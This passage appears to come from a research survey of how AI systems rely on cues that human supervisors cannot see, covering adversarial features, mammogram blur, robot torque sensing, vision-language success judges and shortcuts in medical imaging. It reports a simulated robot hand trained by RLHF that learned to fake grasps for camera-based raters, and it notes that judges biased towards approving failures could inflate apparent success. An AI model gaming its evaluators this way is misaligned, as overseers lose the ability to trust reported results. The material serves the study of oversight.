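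| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Each picture altered towards a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each category altered towards one fixed other category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row provides the strongest evidence. In that set every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, which means it often relied on the faint patterns even though the visible shapes predicted the training labels just as well. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because a little visible information about the new category can leak into the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh showing that this leak accounts for a small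 part of the accuracy.

Another objection is that a network trained on correct labels produced the alterations, so the second network may just have acquired what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that the information could have passed only through the non-robust features.

They also tried the reverse, using a network trained to resist adversarial changes to build pictures that kept mainly the features this network used. Networks given ordinary training on these pictures were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial changes. So the vulnerability comes partly from what the training pictures contain, and changing the pictures can also reduce it.

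Image alterations designed to fool one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled-looking pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks pick up similar features. A supervisor who checks one model's output against another's may therefore be comparing two models that rely on the same invisible cue.

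### Verdicts from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers by removing pixels from pictures rather than adding a perturbation, as adversarial examples do. They repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to a network's classification, replacing them with a uniform value, until only 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture remained, or about 50 pixels. One type of network scored 95.2% on full pictures and 94.8% on the reduced ones. On a random 5% of pixels, it scored 10%, the same as guessing.

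Four people tried to classify 100 of the pictures at several levels of masking. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time on average, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at full pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for the failure in which a network finds strong evidence for a category in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

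The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the procedure chose pixels that suited the network. People might have done better with 5% chosen to suit them. The selected pixels also work poorly for other networks. One network classified the reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but three others reached only 26% to 29%, including one that had the same design and training data as the first and differed only in its random starting point.

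Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the remnants alone. These networks classified remnants of test pictures with about 95% accuracy, and the result held when the network that selected the pixels had a different design. The researchers conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the data. That may be too strong, because a trained network selected the pixels to preserve its own classification. The positions of the remaining pixels could therefore indicate that classification to the new network, even if their values carried little information.

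In larger photographs from ImageNet, some of the cues make sense once someone points them out. A network needed only 9% of a picture on average to reach 90% confidence, and the sufficient pixels were often near the border. For a pizza, these pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. A supervisor can see the plate but would not expect the network to rely on it to identify a pizza.

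Carter and colleagues examined one network trained to resist adversarial changes, and it still showed overinterpretation. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in each picture during training and testing helped more. This lowered one network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on distorted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%.

These experiments also complicate efforts to explain a network's decisions. If a classification depends on fifty scattered pixels, a faithful explanation has to show those pixels, which will look like nonsense to people. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations may mislead people into thinking the network works as intended. Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while it relies on non-robust features.

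### Blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared radiologists with neural networks on breast X-rays, which are closer to a real supervisor's work than tiny photographs of cats and trucks. Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams and said whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. The researchers blurred the exams with a low-pass filter at nine settings, from no blur to severe blur. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random setting, so that no one could remember a sharper version. Five networks judged every exam at every setting.

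Since no radiologist saw every combination, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing results and isolate the effect of blur. In the model, the chance that a reader reports cancer depends on the kind of lesion, the particular case, the reader's habits and the amount of blur. The researchers then measured how far blur lowered readers' tendency to report a malignant lesion, and how well readers still separated malignant cases from the others. They compared each group only with its own performance on sharp images, because the radiologists and networks worked under different conditions.

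The effect of blurring depended on the kind of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, worsened the performance of both radiologists and networks, so those images could not show whether the two used different cues. The networks also did worse when soft tissue lesions, which are larger changes such as masses, were blurred, but the radiologists were almost unaffected. When the researchers combined the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed equally sensitive to blur. An evaluation that reports only an overall figure could miss a similar mismatch.

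Next, seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas in 120 of the exams, and the researchers blurred either the marked areas or everything else. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marks reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. A radiologist who checked a network's prediction by studying only the suspicious area would therefore miss much of the detail the network used.

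The radiologists could see the detail that blurring removed, but their diagnoses did not depend on it, so eyesight does not explain the difference. Earlier work found that radiologists notice blur once it reaches about 0.4 millimetres on the breast, and the experiment went up to 4 millimetres. The finding holds without the three mildest blur settings, which fall below that threshold. This mismatch is milder than missing torque readings, because a supervisor who knew where to look might be able to check the cue.

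It is less clear whether the networks' cue is a bad one. In their preprint, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called it spurious because radiologists manage without it. In the published paper, they dropped that word and concluded only that the cues differ, which is the safer reading. The networks did not need their cue, however, since those trained on blurred images separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as those trained on sharp ones. The set contained only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

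Fine detail can also help people. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed 34 expert radiologists mammograms with the coarse content filtered out. Some came from women whose images looked normal at the time but who developed cancer two to three years later. Two of the four filters improved the radiologists' ability to pick out these early cases. The other two reduced overall performance, and the helpful filters were not adjacent in strength, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a simple filter would let radiologists use a cue they otherwise overlook.

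### Can people anticipate the machine?

Some psychologists think human and machine vision differ less than adversarial examples suggest. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that networks had misclassified and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess the machine's answer. Some pictures were abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were altered digits, photographs or computer-generated objects. In every experiment, at least four out of five participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance.

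*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures. A participant who matched the machine on two pictures counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By this measure, 45% of participants choosing labels at random would have counted as above chance. No participant matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

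| What people chose between | Participants above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels for an abstract pattern | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 48 labels for an abstract pattern | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Eight pictures resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Nine digits for an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
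| Two labels for an altered 3D object | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both measures are correct. The share of participants who scored above chance shows that people and networks have something in common, but average agreement is closer to what a supervisor needs to know, which is how often a person's guess about the machine would be right.

The guesses also depended heavily on the wrong answers available. A network had classified one picture, of a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered participants "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could involve a similar glowing shape. Over ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. With random alternatives, the figure was 49.8%. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels, but a supervisor in the field has no short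 list to choose from.

Zhou and Firestone deliberately used visible alterations, and doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested much fainter alterations. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had slightly altered one version to push networks towards the label "cat" and the other to push them towards "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

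People tended to choose the same picture as the networks, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their answer to the same pair changed with the question, so they were not just choosing the more distorted picture. But with alterations this small, they made the predicted choice only 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations. Although the effect was reliable across 389 participants, it would give an individual supervisor about two extra correct choices in a hundred, and only if someone supplied two versions of the picture and the right question.

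### Patterns in the world or artefacts of processing

If a network uses a pattern that people cannot see, it matters where the pattern comes from. Researchers have mostly argued over whether non-robust features are noise or real properties of the things in the pictures. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) thinks this debate has neglected the possibility that some of these features are artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the way an instrument or a computation processes a signal.

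A lens flare is an artefact of this kind. It reliably indicates a bright light near the camera's field of view, but the glowing disc in the image isn't in the scene. Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sudden jump in a signal is approximated by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots just beside the jump, however many waves are added. The overshoot helps locate the jump but gives a misleading value for the signal there. An artefact can therefore be useful for prediction but mislead anyone who doesn't know how it arises.

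Buckner connects this to an old puzzle about which patterns people should expect to continue. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet only the first seems a sensible prediction. W. V. Quine answered that people evolved to notice the kinds of similarity that helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust the features they notice but, as Buckner points out, no reason to think the features they miss are unreliable. A network that uses features no person can grasp might produce better science, but its predictions would not give people the sense of understanding that many philosophers expect from an explanation.

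Later computer science papers disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of pictures from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network and involve no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the first kind exists, and they acknowledge that the second does too.

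The right response to an invisible cue probably depends on what the cue is. If it turns out to be a cat's whiskers, a person can learn to check it. If it is a camera artefact, it may fail when someone replaces the camera, though it may still be useful for another purpose, as JPEG traces are for detecting generated images.

### From laboratory pictures to systems in use

The laboratory results show that networks can reach correct answers through cues that people miss or ignore, but they don't measure how often deployed systems do so or how often this causes harm. The faintest adversarial alterations are also less reliable outside the laboratory, since a small rotation or change of scale often restores the original classification, as Zhou and Firestone note. Attacks that work on physical objects, such as stickers that make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, tend to be visible.

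Older vision models apply small filters across a picture, while many newer ones use self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. Veerabadran and colleagues compared one model of each type. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects, the self-attention model relied more on shape, as people do, with a shape bias of 46.9% compared with 41.7% for the older type. People also found the picture alterations made using the self-attention model more convincing. Veerabadran and colleagues add that larger models trained on more data cope better with distorted pictures, although people and machines still make different errors.

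This is weak evidence of a trend towards human-like cues, because it rests on a five-percentage-point gap between two models. Experiments by Stojnić and colleagues in 2026 show that some vision models still detect compression traces that people cannot see. Neither result establishes how much the best current models rely on invisible cues in ordinary tasks.

A supervisor can run the same kind of test on a particular system. External validation at another hospital is more realistic, but a drop in accuracy there does not show which difference between the hospitals mattered. Makino and colleagues chose blur because it removes a known kind of information. However, a system may fail on filtered images only because they differ from its training images. Makino and colleagues checked for this by retraining their networks on blurred images, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot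 retrain it.

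## Robot experiments with force, torque and video

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train a simulated hand to grasp a ball, an example Lang and Forré cite. People compared short video clips of its attempts, all from the same camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp it. The evidence is anecdotal, since OpenAI gave no figures for how often people approved these false grasps. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

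A second camera might also have worked, because the gap between hand and ball was visible from the side. Contact forces are harder to judge on camera, since a firm push and a weak one can look the same from every side. Robot arms are convenient for studying this because researchers can train two policies that differ only in whether they receive force readings, then run both on the same task. This is harder to do safely with vehicles that use lidar on public roads.

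### How a robot detects contact

A force of 10 newtons on a robot's hand, half a metre from the elbow and at right angles to the forearm, adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 newton-metres of torque at the elbow. The motors also produce torque to hold the arm up and move it. Software can calculate that torque from a model of the arm and subtract it from the total. The remainder, known as external torque, comes from contact.

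Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTR*, used arms whose joint sensors provide external torque readings, but their gripper had no such sensor, so they relied on the electric current in its motor. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, found that force estimates from a gripper's motor current were off by 4.20 newtons on average, and often indicated substantial force when there was almost none.

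Arms without force sensors still give some indication of contact force, because a position-controlled arm behaves a little like a spring. If the commanded position is 2 cm below a tabletop, the arm stops at the surface and keeps pushing, and the gap between the commanded and actual positions grows with the force. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Gap* by pressing an arm against a digital scale. In slow contact with a rigid surface, the gap accounted for more than 95% of the variation in force. But the arm's effective stiffness differed between two poses by 60% sideways and 81% vertically. Friction, delays and the weight of a held object also affect the gap, so no fixed formula converts it into force.

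Cameras miss much of the force a robot applies. *HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot pressing an eraser against a whiteboard. When the robot presses harder, the position it is commanded to reach moves further behind the board and the torque rises, but the arm and eraser barely move, so the picture stays almost the same.

Force becomes visible when it bends something. Chen and colleagues used a gripper with soft, ribbed fingers and trained a network to estimate the gripping force from pictures of the fingers' shape. The network's average error was 0.91 newtons in three test recordings, much lower than the error of the estimate from motor current. The choice of gripper therefore partly determines what a supervisor can see, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether people could judge the force from the same pictures.

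An ordinary close-up camera can provide a lot of information about contact. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect whether a gripper's pads were touching an object. It was right 99.9% of the time with touch sensors in the pads and 92.7% with a camera on the robot's wrist. Guessing only from how common contact was in the training data was right 81.4% of the time, so the camera removed about 60% of the errors made by guessing. The camera was less informative about contact strength. On a four-level scale, accuracy was 79.2% from the camera and 93.3% from touch. The correct answers came from sensor recordings, which probably favours touch somewhat.

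### What robots lose without torque

In their exoskeleton study, Liang and colleagues trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without the torque readings. Both versions received camera images and joint positions. Researchers call this an ablation, an experiment that removes one input or part and measures what is lost.

| Task | Successes with torque | Successes without torque |
|---|---|---|
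| Press a box against a fixed surface and flip it upright | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Push a box back until no gaps remain behind it | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Reach between two computers and take out a graphics card | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Fetch a drink from a fridge | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In the flipping task, the robot without torque data usually started the flip before it was pressing hard enough, as expected if it could not tell the two identical-looking moments apart. In the pushing task, it often stopped while gaps remained behind the box. The difference of one trial in the fridge task could easily be chance, and a robot can do most of that task by sight.

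An ablation on a robot is only indirect evidence about a human supervisor. The policy without torque still could not time the flip, even though it had exact joint positions, which a person watching a screen does not have. But a person knows how boxes behave and may notice a slight wobble that the network had not learned to use.

Liu and colleagues tested robot policies with and without force readings on four tasks: lifting a box with two arms, pivoting an object upright, moving soft fruit to a bowl and rolling dough. With the objects used in training, the two kinds of policy did about equally well on every task except rolling dough, where the vision-only policy squashed the dough and never rolled it. Camera images look similar throughout the rolling motion, while the torque rises and falls as the arm moves from side to side.

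The gap was much larger with new objects. The vision-only policies succeeded 21.3% of the time on average, compared with 61.2% for policies that also received force readings. Anyone who tested these policies only with familiar objects would have missed most of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also found that a policy may largely ignore its force readings. The readings stay near zero until the robot touches something, whereas the images are informative throughout, so policies tend to learn to rely on the images. To counter this, they blurred the images heavily at the start of training and gradually sharpened them. The resulting policies succeeded with new objects 87.5% of the time. Because a policy may ignore a sensor it has, a supervisor cannot tell from a list of an agent's sensors which ones its decisions depend on.

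In another test, the researchers knocked a box out of the robot's arms after it had lifted it. With new boxes, the vision-only policy lifted the box again in only 4 of 30 trials, and the robot often stood still. The policy with force readings succeeded in 16 trials, and the one trained with blurred images in 27. A falling box is easy to see, so the vision-only policy had the evidence it needed in its images and failed because of what it had learned from them.

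An experiment by Xu and colleagues separates these explanations better. Their robot had to push a two-pin plug into a tight socket without a force sensor. Both policies received camera images and the arm's actual positions, but one also received the commanded positions, which let it detect resistance. When the socket's holes stayed visible, each policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. When the plug hid the holes during contact, the policy with the extra information succeeded in 16 trials and the other in 8. The extra information helped only when the cameras could not show whether the plug had met the faceplate or was sliding into the socket.

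The people who demonstrated the hidden-socket task could not feel the contact either, so Xu and colleagues gave them a side view that the policy never received. In another of their tasks, the robot sorts identical-looking objects weighing 50 and 350 grams. The operators needed to know the weights in advance, while the robot had to infer them from how its arm responded when it lifted them.

A robot can sometimes compensate for a missing sense. Jin and colleagues trained a policy to cope with missing inputs, then removed its touch readings for whole trials. Its success rate fell from 80% to 60% at wiping a whiteboard and from 85% to 55% at moving tofu. These losses are large, but the cameras and joint readings were clearly still useful.

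### Machine judges that watch the video

A robotics experiment can produce thousands of runs, too many for people to review easily. Researchers therefore often ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, whether each run succeeded. They use its answers to reward policies, filter training data or decide when a robot should try again.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. The original data providers had labelled each attempt a success or failure, and in several sources an operator or evaluator who had run the trial supplied the labels. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and most of the rest were deliberate mistakes or edited recordings.

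The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, and the worst scored 0.50, the same as guessing. On one set of staged errors, such as bad grasps and misplaced objects, the best score was 0.95. But on contact-rich assembly, where a robot arm fits parts onto a standard test board, no judge scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, even with three camera views. Later runs on altered images reached 0.65, but with only 124 assembly clips, that difference could be chance.

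Contact that cannot be seen may explain the low assembly scores, but the benchmark does not prove it. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the parts are also small and that judging them may require knowledge of the board. In a sample of errors, they found that judges usually noticed when a robot picked up the wrong object but often missed a slipping grasp or a gripper that had closed on nothing. They call this reading informal because they had not labelled the failures by type and could not count them.

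Four of the sources had recorded force or sound, but the benchmark gave the judges only images and instructions. Giving a judge the force readings for the same clips would test more directly whether the missing channel causes the errors. The judges are also weaker than the best models available by December 2026. A stronger model might use faint visual signs better, but it could not recover a difference that left no trace in the video.

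Navasardyan and colleagues also report a bias towards declaring success, based mainly on their reading of the written reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. After one failed attempt at stacking, the model wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, one camera view seemed to show grapes between the gripper's jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. This is much the same mistake as in the 2017 experiment, except that this model already had the extra views needed to catch it.

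One source consisted of 30 failed kitchen tasks, so every approval was an error. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of the failures in the main comparison and 17 in a later run, which means it approved about half of them. Not every judge was biased towards approval, and two that were built specifically to detect failures called almost everything a failure. One of these, RoboFAC-7B, scored close to 0.50 on FailBench, although it had earlier achieved 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures.

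The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as its balanced accuracy. Suppose a robot truly succeeds in a share p of its runs, and a judge approves a share a of the successes and a share m of the failures. The robot's apparent success rate is then

pa + (1 − p)m.

A hypothetical lenient judge that approves 90% of successes and 70% of failures has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. To this judge, a robot that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 80% of the time. A hypothetical strict judge that approves 30% of successes and 10% of failures has the same balanced accuracy, but the same robot will appear to succeed only 20% of the time. Training on the lenient judge's verdicts could therefore produce deceptive inflation.

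Navasardyan and colleagues tried to improve the judges without retraining them. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose the part of the scene that would show the outcome, then judge a video cropped to that part. This raised its mean balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. The score on assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. Cropping can't show how firmly a small plug is seated, though it can draw attention to the plug.

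A vote among the three strongest judges scored 0.78 overall, slightly better than the best single judge's 0.76, but only 0.55 on assembly. The small overall gain is possible because the judges often make different mistakes. But where the video lacks the necessary information, Mahran's condition applies, and adding more judges who watch the same recording does not help.

All these scores are for machines. Navasardyan and colleagues did not measure how well people judge the same clips. They inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any clip whose label looked wrong or ambiguous, which suggests that people could usually make sense of the remaining labels. However, the inspectors already knew the labels, and they may have removed some of the clips that were hardest to judge by eye. A fair comparison would require people to judge the clips without seeing the labels, with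 separate rates for how often they approve failures and how often they reject successes.

### Letting the operator feel the force

Experiments with robot operators provide better evidence about people. Peng and colleagues built a simulator from recordings of a real robot. The operator moves a physical control arm, and a network predicts the next camera image and the torque on each of the robot's joints. Motors in the control arm then reproduce the contact forces. The researchers can turn off these motors without changing anything else, so the operator sees the same kind of video with or without feeling the contact.

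The network predicted torque fairly accurately, with a typical error between 3.5% and 4.8% of each joint's peak torque on recordings it had not trained on. Operators also worked faster with force feedback. In ten minutes they completed 26 demonstrations of opening a microwave instead of 21, 19 of wiping a whiteboard instead of 8, and 22 of flipping a box instead of 14.

Peng and colleagues then trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task from each condition and tested them on a real robot. They also tested policies trained on demonstrations from the real robot and from an older vision-only simulator, in which neither the operator nor the policy had torque information.

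| Task | Vision-only simulator | Policy gets torque, operator feels nothing | Policy gets torque, operator feels it | Real-robot demonstrations with torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flip a box | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Total | 19 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

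The middle two columns isolate the benefit of letting the people giving the demonstrations feel the contact. Both kinds of policy received torque readings, but the number of successes rose from 25 to 54 with this feedback. Adding torque to the policy's inputs raised successes only from 19 to 25, although that comparison also involves two different simulators.

The demonstrations made without feedback were meant to be complete, successful runs, but the robot learned much less from them. A supervisor who checked only whether each run seemed to finish the task could have accepted demonstrations with poorly controlled force. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to measuring what people miss when they work from video.

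Part of the effect may be specific to the simulator. A real whiteboard stops an operator from pushing through it, but nothing in the simulator stops them when the feedback is off. The operator can then give commands unlike anything in the network's training data, which makes its predictions worse. Peng and colleagues think this explains some of the bad demonstrations. They also acknowledge that the network's errors affect what the operator feels, and that the system does not reproduce sudden slips and impacts well.

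Experiments with real robots support the same conclusion. People using Liang and colleagues' exoskeleton collected demonstrations of box flipping 3.3 times as fast when they could feel the torque. The two studies are not independent, since several researchers worked on both. Liu and colleagues, a separate group, found that people completed 64.7% more tasks with the group's own force-feedback controls than with a passive control arm. But the force-feedback controls also supported the arm's weight and helped keep it in a good posture, so force feedback alone may not account for the improvement.

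### Drawing contact into the picture

Operators need special equipment to feel a robot's forces, but anyone can see them drawn on an image. In *Visible Touch*, Dogan, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted each of a gripper's two fingers with a grid of nine magnetic touch sensors. Software calculates where each sensor would appear in the camera image and draws an arrow there. The arrow's direction and length show the direction and strength of the contact.

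Dogan and colleagues fine-tuned an existing robot policy on images with and without the arrows, using the same 100 demonstrations for each task. Across four real tasks, the arrows raised the success rate by 30.3 percentage points on average, counting each stage of a task separately. The robot picked up a test tube and inserted it into a slot in 16 of 30 trials with arrows and in none without them. It still rarely managed to plug in a charger, succeeding in 2 of 30 trials with arrows and in none without them.

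Some of the improvement probably came from showing the policy where its fingers were, because markers without contact information also helped on several stages. But markers that showed only whether each sensor was touching something did much worse than the full arrows on the harder tasks, so the direction and strength of the contact evidently mattered.

The way a policy receives the information also affects how well it performs. When Dogan and colleagues drew the same arrows in a separate picture instead of over the scene, the robot inserted no tubes in 30 trials. In a simulated benchmark, a policy given a summary of the contact forces as extra numbers alongside its joint positions did worse on average than a policy with no contact information.

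People might find such arrows useful too, but Dogan and colleagues tested only robot policies. It is also unclear how much detail to draw. Nine arrows per finger worked best on the real robot, while one average arrow per finger worked best in simulation, where the points of contact moved around more. A human supervisor might prefer a different level of detail.

### Failure detectors that read touch directly

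A monitoring system can also use touch data without converting it into an image. Jin and colleagues trained a small network, separate from the robot's policy, to detect failures from the recent history of touch forces and joint positions. The failures include a blocked plug and an eraser that has lost proper contact with a whiteboard. If signs of failure persist, the network reports a failure and the policy makes a correction, such as pulling the plug back. Normal operation resumes when the network confirms that the correction has worked.

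The robot could retry up to five times within three minutes. With retries, it successfully inserted a plug in 16 of 20 trials, up from 10, and wiped a whiteboard in all 20, up from 16.

These gains depend on the detector, but also on the policy's training on recovery demonstrations and the robot's extra chances to succeed. A robot that tried again after a fixed delay might also have improved. To isolate the value of touch, researchers could use a video-based detector to trigger the same corrections and compare the results.

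Such a detector can warn a supervisor about a failure the video does not show, but the supervisor still has to know whether to trust the warning. Jin and colleagues' detector and policy are separate networks, yet both rely on the same touch sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. Tugging on the plug would be a check independent of those sensors.

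## Audits of medical imaging models

A supervisor can tug on a plug to check whether a robot has seated it, but can rarely check a diagnosis from an X-ray so quickly. Even a diagnosis that proves correct does not show which cue the model used. Researchers therefore audit the model by changing its input or circumstances and recording how its performance changes. They may mask part of each image, filter out coarse or fine detail, or move the model to a new hospital. They may also stratify the results, calculating them separately for different groups of patients.

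An audit that tests a finished model shows what that model depends on, while one that trains new models on altered images shows only what information the images contain. The two kinds are easy to confuse, especially in the debate about race in X-rays.

### Shortcuts that hospitals share

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, which makes the hospital a powerful shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more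 likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image therefore gives an AUC of 0.861, without using any information about the lungs.

A pneumonia detector trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Within each hospital, where telling the hospitals apart does not help, its AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the AUC on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

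External validation exposed the problem in that case, but it can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors as several groups had early in the pandemic. The images with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites and those without it from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. The loss persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted as positive only Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

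To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these markers between images with and without COVID-19. The swaps changed the detectors' output in the expected direction, and changed it more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This showed that the detectors used the markers, which the maps had only suggested.

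The half of the performance that survived in Spain may also have depended partly on shortcuts. The detectors relied partly on how patients were positioned, and positioning also differed between the positive and negative images in the Spanish collection. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if men test positive more often in both places, sex will help a detector in both. An external test cannot expose a shortcut that works equally well at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease, but they inferred this without measuring how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

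### Recognising race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied a signal that, unlike a side marker, nobody has been able to point out to a radiologist. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including in tests on collections from other hospitals. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

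Radiologists widely assume that chest x-rays do not show race, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that neural networks can identify race from them. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) say only that radiologists do not train for the task and that nobody has shown they can do it.

The networks may have recognised something else that differs between groups, such as body build or disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to predict race from those factors alone.

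| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses recorded for the X-ray | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.65 at best |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

A single number such as body-mass index leaves out much of what an X-ray shows about a person's build, so the researchers also tested the networks among patients with similar body-mass indexes. The AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was 0.91 to 0.95.

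Next they trained networks on degraded images. Blurring greatly reduced the networks' performance only when it was severe. When only very fine detail remained, people could no longer make out any anatomy, yet the networks still performed well. Networks also did better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, which look like sixteen grey squares. Because the researchers trained these networks on the degraded images, the results show that information about race exists at many levels of detail, but not which of it a network uses when given the original image.

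No single region was responsible either. The researchers divided each image into nine parts and found that removing any one made little difference. In most cases, one part alone gave almost the same AUC as the whole image. Because the network could get the same information from several parts, an auditor who masked them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Masking the areas highlighted by saliency maps lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

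### Grey levels and camera settings

Burns and colleagues tested whether the overall mix of greys in chest X-rays could explain how models predict race. They reduced 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each grey level, discarding the pixels' positions. Their best model predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77. Anatomy could still be the source, because body build also affects how much of an image is light or dark.

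The way hospitals take X-rays could affect the greys too, so Burns and colleagues compared images from one model of scanner, taken at the same voltage and with similar exposures. The mix of greys still differed significantly between racial groups, but predictions based on it became erratic. One network reached an AUC of 0.75 with only the voltage fixed, but 0.40, worse than guessing, with the exposure restricted as well. Networks given the full images under the same restrictions stayed at 0.99, so the grey levels can be only part of the explanation.

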